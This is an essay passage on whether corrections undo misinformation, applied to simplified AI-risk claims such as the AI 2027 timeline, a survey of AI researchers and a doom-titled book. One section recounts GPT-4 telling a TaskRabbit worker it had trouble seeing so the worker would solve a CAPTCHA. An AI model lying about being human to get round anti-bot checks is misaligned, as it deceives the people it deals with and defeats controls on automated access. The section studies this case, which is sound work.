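Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave students at the University of Michigan 13 short reports about a fire at a stationery warehouse. The fire captain suspects a short circuit in a closet's wiring. In the fifth report, a police investigator says the closet had held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Later reports mention thick, oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, all of which paint and gas would explain. In the eleventh report, the same investigator says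 the closet had been empty.

The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and answered a questionnaire. Ten questions asked for facts from the reports. Ten more asked for inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions, and the last two checked whether the students had noticed a correction.

Students who read the correction gave an average of 3.40 answers that relied on the paint and gas, not significantly fewer than the 3.88 given by students who never read it. Yet 80% of the corrected students remembered the correction. Few students in any group blamed the paint outright, and when the researchers asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% named the paint. Asking people whether they still believed the claim would therefore have missed most of its influence.

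Another group read that the closet was empty and that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. They remembered the shop but gave only 1.13 answers about paint and gas on average. Students evidently used the paint and gas in their answers only when these helped explain what had happened.

Most researchers cite the version of the experiment that Johnson and Seifert published in 1994. It compared readers who received a correction with readers who had learnt from the start that the closet was empty. The corrected readers referred to the paint and gas much more often, by about 1.5 standard deviations. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers and multiple-choice answers, and found the effect again.

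They also discuss a 2019 result that is harder to interpret. Corrected readers mentioned the paint and gas no more often than a control group did, but the control group had read the correction without the original claim, so it too had heard of a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas. Perhaps the correction had worked, or perhaps denying that the cans were there had given the control group the idea. If so, correcting a slogan could give the idea to people who had never heard it.

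### A gap in the story or a lapse of memory

One explanation is that people build a mental model of an event and dislike leaving a gap in it. Without the paint, nothing explains the oily smoke and the explosions, so readers note the correction but don't fully revise the model. The other explanation, which could also be true, is that memory keeps both the claim and the correction. The claim comes to mind automatically, but recalling the correction takes effort that people sometimes don't make in time.

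Johnson and Seifert tested the idea of a gap in a second experiment with 81 students. Some learnt that the closet was empty and that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags, which pointed to arson.

| What the students read | Answers that fit paint and gas | Answers that fit arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then an empty closet | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
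| Paint and gas, then an empty closet and petrol-soaked rags | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Empty closet from the start, then petrol-soaked rags | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The bare denial had almost no effect, although 95% of the students who got it remembered it. Students who were given another cause instead explained the fire almost as if they had never heard of the paint. They still remembered the paint and gas, though, and mentioned them nearly as often as everyone else who had read about them.

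*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) also supports the idea of incomplete revision. In its experiment, 435 people read a report about a waterworks that shut down after fish died. One source blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals, and another later said there was no evidence against the company. Each source was either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some readers learnt whether a source was the journalist or the blogger before reading its statement, and others only afterwards.

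Knowing the source of the accusation affected readers' answers only if they knew it before reading the accusation. If continued influence depended only on what people recall when they answer, learning the source afterward should have affected their answers too. Readers who knew beforehand that the accusation came from a credible journalist built it more firmly into their picture of the event, and more of it survived the retraction. Hey and colleagues concluded that recall alone can't explain the effect, though incomplete revision alone couldn't explain some of their results either.

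This is awkward for a campaigner who plans to say later that she was simplifying, because her listeners may not discount what they have already absorbed. The experiment was about bloggers and journalists, so this is only a guess, but it seems safer to tell listeners at the start that the message is simplified than to admit it later.

### How much influence remains?

The average effect across many studies is much smaller than the effect in the original experiment. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections don't entirely remove the influence of a false claim. The correlation was −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, and barely reached statistical significance.

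Corrections looked less effective for scientific claims. A 2023 meta-analysis concluded that attempts to debunk science misinformation "were, on average, not successful", with an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, too uncertain to rule out zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this figure combined two different measures. Some studies measure how far a correction lowers belief in a false claim, while others measure how much more strongly people believe the claim after a correction than people who never heard it. The meta-analysis had counted the drop in belief as positive and the remaining belief as negative, then averaged them.

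Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, objects to averaging how much a correction lowers belief with how much of the false belief remains. Someone who hoped to lose ten pounds and lost five would not average the two and conclude that the diet had no effect. When he separated the two measures, corrections lowered belief by 0.48 standard deviations and left 0.39 behind. On those figures, a correction undoes a little over half of the damage.

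Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended their 2023 method. They had never said that corrections have no effect, and they put the drop in belief at 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). They had combined the measures partly because only 28% of the experiments reported both, and partly because each set of results looked lopsided. Researchers who study corrections may not publish the ones that fail, and researchers who study lingering beliefs may not publish cases where little of the belief remains.

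That would make both halves of the estimate too large. It also means that the drop and the remainder come mostly from different experiments, so "a little over half" is very rough. Simmons warns against citing any of these averages, including his own, because the underlying studies differ so much. It is safer to conclude only that corrections usually help but often leave some of the first message's effect in place.

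The effect of a correction also depends on the kind of claim being corrected. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, pooled 65 tests and found a correlation between correction and belief of 0.48 for false claims that researchers had made up, but only 0.14 for those from the real world (roughly 1.1 and 0.3 standard deviations). People have no feelings about a fictional stationery warehouse and have not heard about it from friends. Campaign slogans belong with the real-world claims.

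### What makes a correction work better

Repeating a denial more forcefully doesn't seem to help. Bush, Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *The Implications of Corrections*, suspected that people who hear a claim and then its denial wonder why anyone made the claim. Listeners normally assume that a speaker has good reason for what she says, so they may keep looking for some truth in the claim. The researchers gave 116 students different versions of the warehouse story and counted the answers that relied on paint and gas.

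Students who read that the closet had been empty gave 2.16 such answers. Those who read that no paint or gas had been stored anywhere on the premises gave 3.16, although this increase was not statistically significant. Corrections that explained the mistake worked best. Students gave 1.74 such answers when they read that a truckers' strike had stopped a delivery of paint and gas, and 1.85 when they read that the cans had turned out to hold coffee and soda. Students whose story never mentioned paint or gas gave 0.70.

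A teacher can easily explain a mistake in this way, as the Colorado physics lecturers did with Bohr's atom. A campaigner who was sincerely mistaken can do the same by saying what evidence misled her. One who told a lie-to-children would have to admit that she knew better and didn't think her listeners could follow the truth.

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections are less effective when people heard the claim many times, when it came from a credible source, and when time passed before the correction. Campaigns aim to repeat their message and have credible sources deliver it, and waiting to correct it until the public is ready guarantees a delay. But they also found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the original claim, which gives campaigners an advantage in correcting their own messages.

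Detailed warnings and reminders also seem to help. In an experiment reported in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), researchers told some people beforehand, in detail, how false information can keep affecting their reasoning. These people then relied on it less, but still relied on it somewhat. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reported that simple reminders make the effect of a correction last longer. A campaigner who used a reminder would have to reach the same people at least three times, with the claim, the correction and the reminder.

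Even a correction that people accept may not change how they feel. *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don't Always Matter*, a 2026 doctoral thesis from the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, found that corrections did more to convince people that a claim was false than to improve the bad opinions it had given them. Negative claims about COVID-19 stayed persuasive after a correction. The thesis attributes this partly to conclusions that people draw from the original claim and that corrections rarely mention. Someone who hears that an indifferent AI will kill everyone might conclude that the people building it are monsters, and might still think so after accepting a lower estimate of the death toll.

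The evidence on opinions is mixed, however. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which one false and damaging statement about a person strongly affected what readers thought of him. After a retraction, a small effect remained in one experiment and none in the other two.

### Eighteen months of Listerine

The best test outside a laboratory is the corrective advertising for Listerine mouthwash. Warner-Lambert had advertised Listerine to Americans as a remedy for colds and sore throats since 1921. In 1975 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, found that it was not a remedy for either. The commission ordered the company to stop making the claim and to include a correction in its next $10 million of advertising, about a year's budget, according to Time's *Corrective ads for Listerine*.

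The Federal Trade Commission wanted the correction to begin "Contrary to prior advertising". Judge J. Skelly Wright (1977), in *Warner-Lambert Company, Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent*, upheld the order for the appeals court but removed those four words. The remaining text, "Listerine will not help prevent colds or sore throats or lessen their severity", did not tell viewers that the company had previously claimed the opposite.

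The audience also didn't hear why the claim was wrong. The Commission could have explained that Listerine kills bacteria in the mouth but viruses cause colds, so a product that kills germs can still be useless against a cold. Instead, people got a bare denial, the kind of correction that did so badly in the warehouse experiments.

Armstrong, Gurol and Russ, in *A Comparison of the Listerine Corrective Advertisement with Specially Designed Corrective Messages*, showed the real corrective advertisement to people in a laboratory. They scored each viewer on three false claims by multiplying how strongly she believed each one by how prominent it was in her mind, then adding up the results. The average score fell 62%, from 8.1 to 3.1. An earlier survey by the same researchers found that prominent false beliefs had fallen by only 21% nationwide after 18 months of corrective advertising. A separate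 survey found an 11% fall in belief.

The laboratory audience had to pay attention, but people at home saw an old commercial about bad breath with one new sentence added, which many presumably never noticed. The 21% therefore includes both viewers who missed the correction and viewers who heard it and kept their old belief. Armstrong and colleagues add that false beliefs are harder to correct when people have held them for a long time or when experience appears to confirm them. Most colds go away, so Listerine would have appeared to work for anyone who gargled with it every winter.

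Gurol and Sotnick, in *Does Corrective Advertising Affect the True Claims?*, found that people who watched an advertisement containing a correction came away believing its true claims considerably more. At least in the laboratory, then, advertisers' worry that a correction would discredit the true claims was exaggerated. A campaigner who withdraws one exaggeration need not expect people to reject everything else she says in the same message.

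### What happens to trust?

*The Effects of Corrective Advertising on Company Image* (Armstrong, Franke and Russ, 1982) used four rounds of national telephone surveys and found a small but significant drop in Warner-Lambert's image over the course of the corrections. *Intended and Unintended Effects of Corrective Advertising on Beliefs and Evaluations* (Johar, 1996) found that people who had thought well of an advertiser rated it lower after a correction, but people who already disliked it did not. For a campaign, the people who could lose trust in this way are its supporters.

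An experiment published in 2020 by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner is closer to public warnings about AI. It tested how Americans reacted to scientific projections about COVID-19. In the short term, playing down the uncertainty could raise support for relying on the science. When scientists then reversed their projections, that gain could shrink, and trust could fall.

A loss of trust would also weaken the correction itself. In *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits*, people believed a correction more when its source seemed expert and honest. Corrections also worked better when labeled as fact-checks than when presented as one side of a scientific disagreement. A campaigner who admits that she knowingly said something false gives people a reason to doubt her honesty, and therefore her correction. Any refined estimate of how many people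 an AI would kill would also be one side of a disagreement.

None of these experiments quite tests a lie-to-children. Mouthwash companies were protecting their sales, and scientists who revise a projection have usually learnt something new. People might more readily forgive someone who says she simplified to help them understand, as students usually do, or they might find it patronising. Without a direct test, the mouthwash results are at most a reason to expect some harm.

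### Easy reading and overconfidence

Simple texts can cause another problem, even when every word is true. In 2017 the psychologist Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues had laypeople read real science articles, some written for the public and some for experts. Readers agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and were more confident in their own judgement of them. The researchers call this the easiness effect and worry that it leads people to underestimate how much they depend on experts.

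Real articles for the public differ from those for experts in more than difficulty. They also tend to leave out the caveats, so readers' confidence may not come from ease alone. Whatever its source, that confidence makes it harder to correct a message later. A pupil who finds the Bohr atom easy still has to take the next course if she wants the qualification. A member of the public who thinks she has understood the danger of AI from one sentence has no such reason to go on, and may feel she knows enough to dismiss the refined version if she meets it.

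### Correcting a falsehood and refining a rough truth

Most of this research is about claims that were simply wrong. The closet was empty, and Listerine doesn't prevent colds. A refinement keeps part of the first message, so it may be easier to accept. "A takeover by misaligned AI would kill everyone" and "it would probably kill about half of us" describe much the same events with different death tolls, so a person can move from the first to the second without leaving a gap in her understanding of what would happen. Walter and Murphy found that corrections that appeal to coherence work especially well, with a correlation of 0.55.

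The warehouse experiments suggest that the AI's supposed motive would be harder to correct than the death toll. The paint stayed in students' reasoning because it explained the smoke and the explosions. Indifference plays the same explanatory role in "misaligned AI kills everyone because it doesn't care at all". If Christiano is right that conflict and spite also matter, a campaigner would have to offer those causes in its place, as the firefighters' rags replaced the paint. Even then, some listeners would probably keep reasoning as if the AI were merely indifferent.

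A refinement is also easier to miss than a flat retraction. A listener who remembers only that AI is deadly will hear nothing new in an estimate of 50%. Another may take the lower number to mean that the campaigners have backed down. The Colorado student who still wrote about an "orbiting electron" had missed the change in much the same way.

A defender of the first message could even welcome the continued influence effect. If part of the first message outlasts the correction, people who hear both might stay more worried than those who hear only the refined version, which would ease Dai's fear that people would become too calm. But the first message would then be useful because the correction had partly failed. By contrast, a teacher who introduces negative numbers hopes students will drop "you cannot take 3 from 2" and keep only the habit of borrowing a ten.

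## What happened when simplified claims about AI risk were refined?

Several well-known claims about the dangers of AI now have more careful versions, sometimes because the first version was a mistake and sometimes because the speakers changed their minds. A claim was a lie-to-children only if the speakers already knew the more careful version when they gave the public the simpler one. Outsiders can rarely establish this, but the people behind one famous claim have published dated records of what they believed.

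### The year in *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario for the next few years of AI that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described as their "best guess". In the scenario, AI systems come close to doing all the programming at a fictional company called OpenBrain in early 2027. They speed up the research that produces their successors, and about a year later the company has a superintelligence. In one ending, misaligned AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, gets its AIs under control, and humanity survives.

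Someone who knew only the title *AI 2027* would have assumed that its authors expected superhuman AI in 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* later gave their actual forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as an AI that beats the top human experts at practically every mental task. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led the project, had a median of 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, which means he thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by 2027. In February 2025 he moved his median to 2028. When the scenario came out two months later, his co-author Eli Lifland's median was 2031.

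A forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year for AGI and still have a later median. She might give a 10% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spread the other 45% over the decades after that. Her most likely year, the mode, is 2027. Her median is 2029, because her probabilities add up to 45% by the end of 2028 and 55% by the end of 2029. The median is later than the mode because AGI could come much later than 2027 but not much earlier.

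The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the AI 2027 scenario to make it more engaging, openly qualified its timeline in his launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which he subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered "Sort of no". They had kept 2027 because it was still the year Kokotajlo considered most likely, "and because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested that readers think of the scenario as 80th percentile for speed, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that fast.

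The authors therefore knew when they published that the title suggested an earlier date than their medians. The title was a knowing simplification, but not a good example of a lie-to-children, because a year in a title is a very weak claim and a footnote on the front page gave the longer medians. The authors also didn't choose 2027 to prepare readers to understand 2028. Kokotajlo said that moving the story back a year would have taken a lot of extra time without changing its implications much. One of the authors later proposed that a scenario can use the modal year if it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are transparent about it. Alexander's estimate of one chance in five is within that range.

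Far more people saw the title than can have read the footnote. In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the AI Futures Project reported that almost a million people had visited its website within a few weeks and that 166,000 had watched an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander. A video about the scenario by the careers charity 80,000 Hours had 8.9 million views by December 2025. The average viewer watched 29% of it, so many would have missed even a spoken caveat unless it came early. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a paragraph to the scenario's introduction explaining that 2027 was their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Anyone who opens the page now can see it, but most of the first million visitors presumably came before it was added.

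On a podcast about AI safety research, in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the title *AI 2027* had helped make people focus on the date more than the team had expected. Some fixed on exactly 2027 or were annoyed to find that it wasn't the median. He still thought many people had changed their minds in the right direction, because the team wanted to convey that AGI could come quickly. Kokotajlo had wanted to call the scenario "What 2027 Looks Like", after a successful post he wrote in 2021. He later thought that only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better than the title they used. Another forum contributor replied that no alternative would have drawn as much attention.

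AI 2027 has two endings, partly because the team worried that readers of a single ending would think them more confident than they were, according to Lifland. He explained that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people something to examine, so they made each ending as specific as they could while keeping it plausible. For example, they gave the AIs a particular set of goals that he thought had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. He also put the chance that such AIs would kill all humans below 50%, and many of his co-authors were close to 50%. Everyone dies in 2030 in one ending, but readers would be wrong to take that as the team's forecast.

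### A correction that made headlines

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now said "around 2030". The group released a new forecasting model the next month. Newspapers rarely tell readers that a medical finding has failed, but they covered this revision because the original forecast had been news. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, and the Irish Examiner ran the story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The Independent, The Washington Post, Inc and the Daily Mirror also covered it.

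The refined version thus reached a mass audience in garbled form, although nobody has counted how many of those readers had seen the first message. The AI Futures Project complained that some of the articles implied the authors had once been confident of 2027. Some compared the old mode with a new median, so part of the apparent delay came from switching statistics. Some attributed the new model's default forecast to Kokotajlo, although the website said it came from Lifland's more cautious settings. The group has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default. The Independent did include Kokotajlo's statement that the team's timelines were already "longer than 2027 when we published".

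Compared on the same measure, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years if 2028 means the middle of that year. Lifland's had moved from 2031 to January 2035. Yet Voss (2026) still told readers of a small AI news site in October 2026, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, that Kokotajlo had gone from 2027 to 2034. By then Kokotajlo had twice moved his forecasts earlier, though those later revisions were for automated coding, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

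| When he made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| April 2025, when the scenario came out | AGI | 2028 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coding | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coding | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coding | November 2027 |

The April figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the August figure from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland and Kokotajlo also revised their estimate of how closely progress matched the scenario's pace. In February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later added a note near the top of the post raising the estimate to about 75% based on more data. By August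 they thought it was between 70% and 90%.

Their forecasts moved again in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their main reason was a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. From this they calculated that AI itself had progressed 1.7 times as fast, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario.

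This was clearly a change of mind. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model forecast, so the group can't have been keeping the new view from the public until it was ready. The press also followed the change, and nine days after the announcement *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year.

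By then, someone who had seen the title in 2025 and heard nothing since was closer to the forecasters' view than someone who had believed the January headlines. This was luck, because nobody knew in April 2025 that the forecasts would swing back. A forecaster who promises the public a more accurate date in the future doesn't know whether it will be earlier or later than the first one, and may have to revise it before most people have heard it.

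### Half of AI researchers

Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of technology companies, wrote on his website that half of AI researchers put the risk of human extinction from a failure to control AI at 10% or more. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, made nearly the same claim in *Time* magazine. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a rebuttal that quotes both men, objects that people now repeat the claim as fact at conferences and in podcasts.

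The claim comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group, ran in the summer of 2022. It contacted about 4,271 people who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 738 of them, or 17%, answered at least part of the survey. When asked about the long-run effects of AI that could match people at essentially any job, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

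"Half of AI researchers" therefore means "half of those who answered". The true figure for everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 8% (48% of 17%), if none of the other 83% shared the worry, to about 91% (8% + 83%), if all of them did, though neither extreme is likely. AI Impacts says in its methods *FAQ* that it worked hard to avoid attracting only people with a particular view, and one forum commenter suggested a bet that a higher response rate wouldn't change the result. But Harris and Tegmark's wording still depends on nonrespondents thinking much like respondents.

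The word "extinction" is also slightly too narrow. AI Impacts asked about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, so a researcher who expected people to survive under the permanent control of machines would count as well. Harris's phrase about control fits a question that only 162 people answered. With a sample that small, chance alone could shift a result of 50% by about 8 percentage points in either direction, even if the 162 were typical.

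The rebuttal calculates a 4% response rate by dividing the number of those answers by the number of people AI Impacts contacted. That would be fair only if AI Impacts had asked all 4,271 people the question. The rebuttal's title also goes too far, because replies too few to show that half of AI researchers hold a belief are also too few to disprove it.

A larger survey in 2023 supports the rebuttal less than its readers might expect. AI Impacts got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Depending on how the survey asked, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. "Half" still roughly fits the people who answered, although it is near the top of the range. But 68% of respondents also thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, which the slogan leaves out. Scientific American's *AI Survey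 Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* summarised one result as half of respondents giving a probability of 5% or more, and objected to the framing of the questions. Speakers can therefore cite a real result using either the 5% or the 10% threshold.

Whether Harris or Tegmark told a lie-to-children depends on whether they had the response rate and the exact question in mind when they wrote, which their sentences don't show. People can easily lose such details without meaning to mislead anyone. When a writer on LessWrong referred to "48% of researchers", other users objected. The writer replied that the problem had seemed obvious enough, since both surveys discussed it, but changed the wording to make clear that the figure came from a survey. Everyone who read the post afterwards saw the corrected wording. Nobody seems to have measured how many people who heard the claim from Harris, or read it in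 *Time*, have learnt what the survey asked or how few people answered.

### GPT-4 and the gig worker

The best-known story about a deceptive AI dates from March 2023. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have trouble seeing.

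The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's non-profit, ran the test, and many news outlets covered it. Vice reported that ARC had tested a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI released, and that the released version was better at solving problems.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also published a log of the test, which shows that a researcher intervened, a detail most retellings leave out. The model tried to log in to a CAPTCHA-solving service and met another CAPTCHA. It reasoned that it could delegate the puzzle to another instance of itself, though that instance would presumably have been no better at solving it. According to ARC, the researcher then replaced the model's reasoning with a hint that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs but the worker could, and the model went back to the worker. ARC printed the human-written step in red.

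How much it matters that the short version omits the hint depends on what the story is used to show. The hint was to ask the worker for help again, not to claim a disability, so the story loses little as an example of a model deceiving someone. Used that way, it is a caricature in Walsh and Currie's terms. It becomes what they call a myth when it is used as an example of a model finding its own way round an obstacle, which is misleading because a person supplied a step that the model had missed.

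The correction was available from the start or soon after. In *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a blogger guessed that most people had heard only the sensational version, that a minority might have read a post by a Professor Mitchell questioning it, and that very few had opened the six-page log. The blogger also found a note on the evaluators' website that directly contradicted the main text but appeared only when readers moved the mouse over the right place.

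One person's guess about other people's reading is weak evidence, but the uncorrected story certainly persists in some places. The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. In August 2026, the short summary in its entry *TaskRabbit worker* still described GPT-4 as posing as a visually impaired person and did not mention human help. A researcher who starts there has to follow the links to learn about that help.

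Most people who told the short version had probably never seen the log. If so, they were repeating an incomplete account without knowing a better one. Someone who had read the log and still told an audience that GPT-4 did it all by itself would be closer to telling a lie-to-children, but only if she thought the false version would help the audience understand the true one.

### A bestseller and its website

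*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes closer to having a second lesson, because Yudkowsky and Soares prepared a large set of web pages to go with it. They wrote the book for a wide audience, and its publisher advertises it as an instant *New York Times* bestseller. The British blurb includes the line "the technology may be complex, but the facts are simple". MIRI's communications team assembled the web pages, which follow the order of the book, so readers can look up the page for a chapter after finishing it.

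Some people may reach the supplement through other media. 80,000 Hours, which made the popular video about *AI 2027*, also made one about this book. The video's web page, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, lists the supplement under further material from the authors. It also lists critiques by Joe Carlsmith, Will MacAskill and others. A viewer who wants the refined version has to go to that page and pick the right link from a long list.

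*Resources for Introduction* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the book to stand on its own and cover the whole core argument. They intended the online supplement for people with a particular question or objection, not as a correction or as something to read from beginning to end. Some pages refer readers back to the book. *Resources for Chapter 2* does so for gradient descent, the procedure developers use to train an AI, *Resources for Chapter 6* for how an AI could beat humanity in a fight, and *Resources for Chapter 12* for the benefits that people hope will outweigh the risks. A reader who used only the website would miss a good part of the argument.

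Much of what the supplement adds is detail, such as why modern AIs differ from software that people write by hand. It does qualify the title in one place, a page that disclaims complete certainty. But on another page, *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares writes of AI companies and superintelligence that "If they get there, everyone dies", without qualification. Readers may therefore find either the refined version or the first message again, depending on which question they look up.

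Some of the endorsements on that second page are more cautious than the authors. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists praised a compelling case that superhuman AI would "almost certainly" annihilate humanity, a hedge missing from the book's title. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's AI centre, was sceptical that current AI development will lead to human extinction, though he thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. People who open the page to ask about campaign tactics can find these doubts about extinction there, even if they are not looking for them.

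The page explains why its authors don't simplify their message into a lie-to-children. Some people had advised them to talk about job losses or bioterrorism and keep their fear of superintelligence to themselves. They reject this as dishonest, and they expect audiences to notice, because people tend to argue badly for concerns they consider secondary. They add that the remedies for deepfakes wouldn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence. They also doubt there is time to "slowly ease people into considering this risk" over many years by starting with simpler issues.

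Yudkowsky and Soares also think a simpler message is unnecessary because frank talk gets a better reception. Soares describes dinners at which people raised the danger of terrorists using AI, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about a self-improving AI that might wipe out humanity and could exist within three years. But Soares is offering this evidence for his own argument, and officials who dine with him are an unusual audience. In Trippenbach and colleagues' survey, messages about existential risk came last. Both findings could be true of their own audiences. Although Yudkowsky and Soares disapprove of a false front, they chose a title that they later had to qualify.

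Even so, the title isn't a lie-to-children. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods, so the title slightly overstates their view rather than replacing it with a cruder one. Greenblatt and Christiano would call the claim mistaken, but a sincere mistake needs a different remedy from a lie.

There seem to be no public figures for visits to the supplement. The AI Futures Project counted its visitors within weeks, so MIRI could presumably do the same. If MIRI published how many people have opened the page that qualifies the title, comparing that number with the book's sales would give a rough upper limit on the share of buyers who have read the qualification online.

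## Can an uncorrected falsehood be justified?

A campaigner who expects most of her audience never to hear a correction can still defend a false message by arguing that it benefits people without one. Lepoutre makes the fullest case for this. He rejects the school analogy, so he doesn't think an educational falsehood needs a later lesson to justify it. It must improve people's understanding while they still believe it, and he thinks scientists may sometimes tell such a falsehood even if it deceives the public.

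His defence covers only cases where the speaker knows a statement is inaccurate and could easily say something closer to the truth. It excludes honest mistakes and the unavoidable imprecision of any short description. This makes it narrower, and more useful here, than Cohen and Stewart's remark that everything a human mind can grasp is a lie-to-children.

### The hole in the ozone layer

In 1985 scientists discovered that the ozone layer, which protects the earth from dangerous ultraviolet light, had become very thin above Antarctica. Strictly speaking, there was no hole. Lepoutre takes the story from the historian Sebastian Grevsmuhl, who found that a referee had objected to the word "hole" in the title of an important early paper, and that it was changed to "decrease". The key findings first appeared as a simple graph of ozone falling over the years, which was accurate and didn't look like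 a hole.

The public's idea of an ozone hole came from a NASA satellite picture. The picture used a single colour for each wide band of measurements, which hid most of the differences in thickness. It also exaggerated the thin region by giving it a sharp edge, so it looked like a gap in an otherwise sound layer. Unlike the graph, the picture showed something familiar. Few people have any feeling for stratospheric ozone, but most people understand a hole in a shield, and one sociologist compared the image to the shields on the Starship Enterprise. Governments soon sped up the phase-out of the chemicals responsible, and Grevsmuhl thinks the image did a great deal to teach the public about the danger.

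Lepoutre's three mechanisms are simplification, exaggeration and familiarity. He treats them as distinct but says they often work together, because making something look familiar generally means simplifying some of its features and exaggerating others. A globe that shows the whole earth in one colour for its average temperature is wrong about almost every region, but it makes the warming easy to see. A story about climate research may give too much credit to one or two scientists and skip the peer review, but people remember stories better than lists of facts. The greenhouse metaphor conveys that the atmosphere traps heat, but it leaves out the oceans' role and makes the warming seem faster than it is.

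A person who believes there is a literal hole in the ozone layer has a false belief, which Lepoutre counts as a drawback. He weighs it against the benefit by considering how much each fact explains. The loss of ozone explains why skin cancer becomes more likely and why phytoplankton decline, while whether the damaged region is a hole or a thin patch explains hardly anything more. This resembles Strevens's rule that a good idealisation misstates only what makes no difference, except that Lepoutre applies it to statements the audience takes literally.

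The ozone hole is a poor test of whether deception is ever justified. Atmospheric scientists knew the hole was a metaphor and often put the word in quotation marks, and Lepoutre admits it is unclear from the history whether anyone wanted the public to take it literally. He also argues that the picture draws attention to the thin region whether or not viewers know that it exaggerates. If he is right, a caption admitting the exaggeration would have done no harm, so there was no reason to leave it out. The US Environmental Protection Agency now tells its readers that the hole is not really a hole.

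### When honesty seems to do worse

Deception is necessary only if people must believe something false to learn something true. Lepoutre's better example is a panel of climate scientists, most of whom expect the sea to rise by about the same amount. One member's estimate is far from the others, but he lets the panel announce the majority's figure as its position. Every word of the announcement may be true, but listeners will conclude that the scientists agree more than they do, as the panel intends. Lepoutre thinks this false belief can lead people to the true belief that strong evidence supports the figure, because many wrongly take disagreement among scientists as a sign of bad science.

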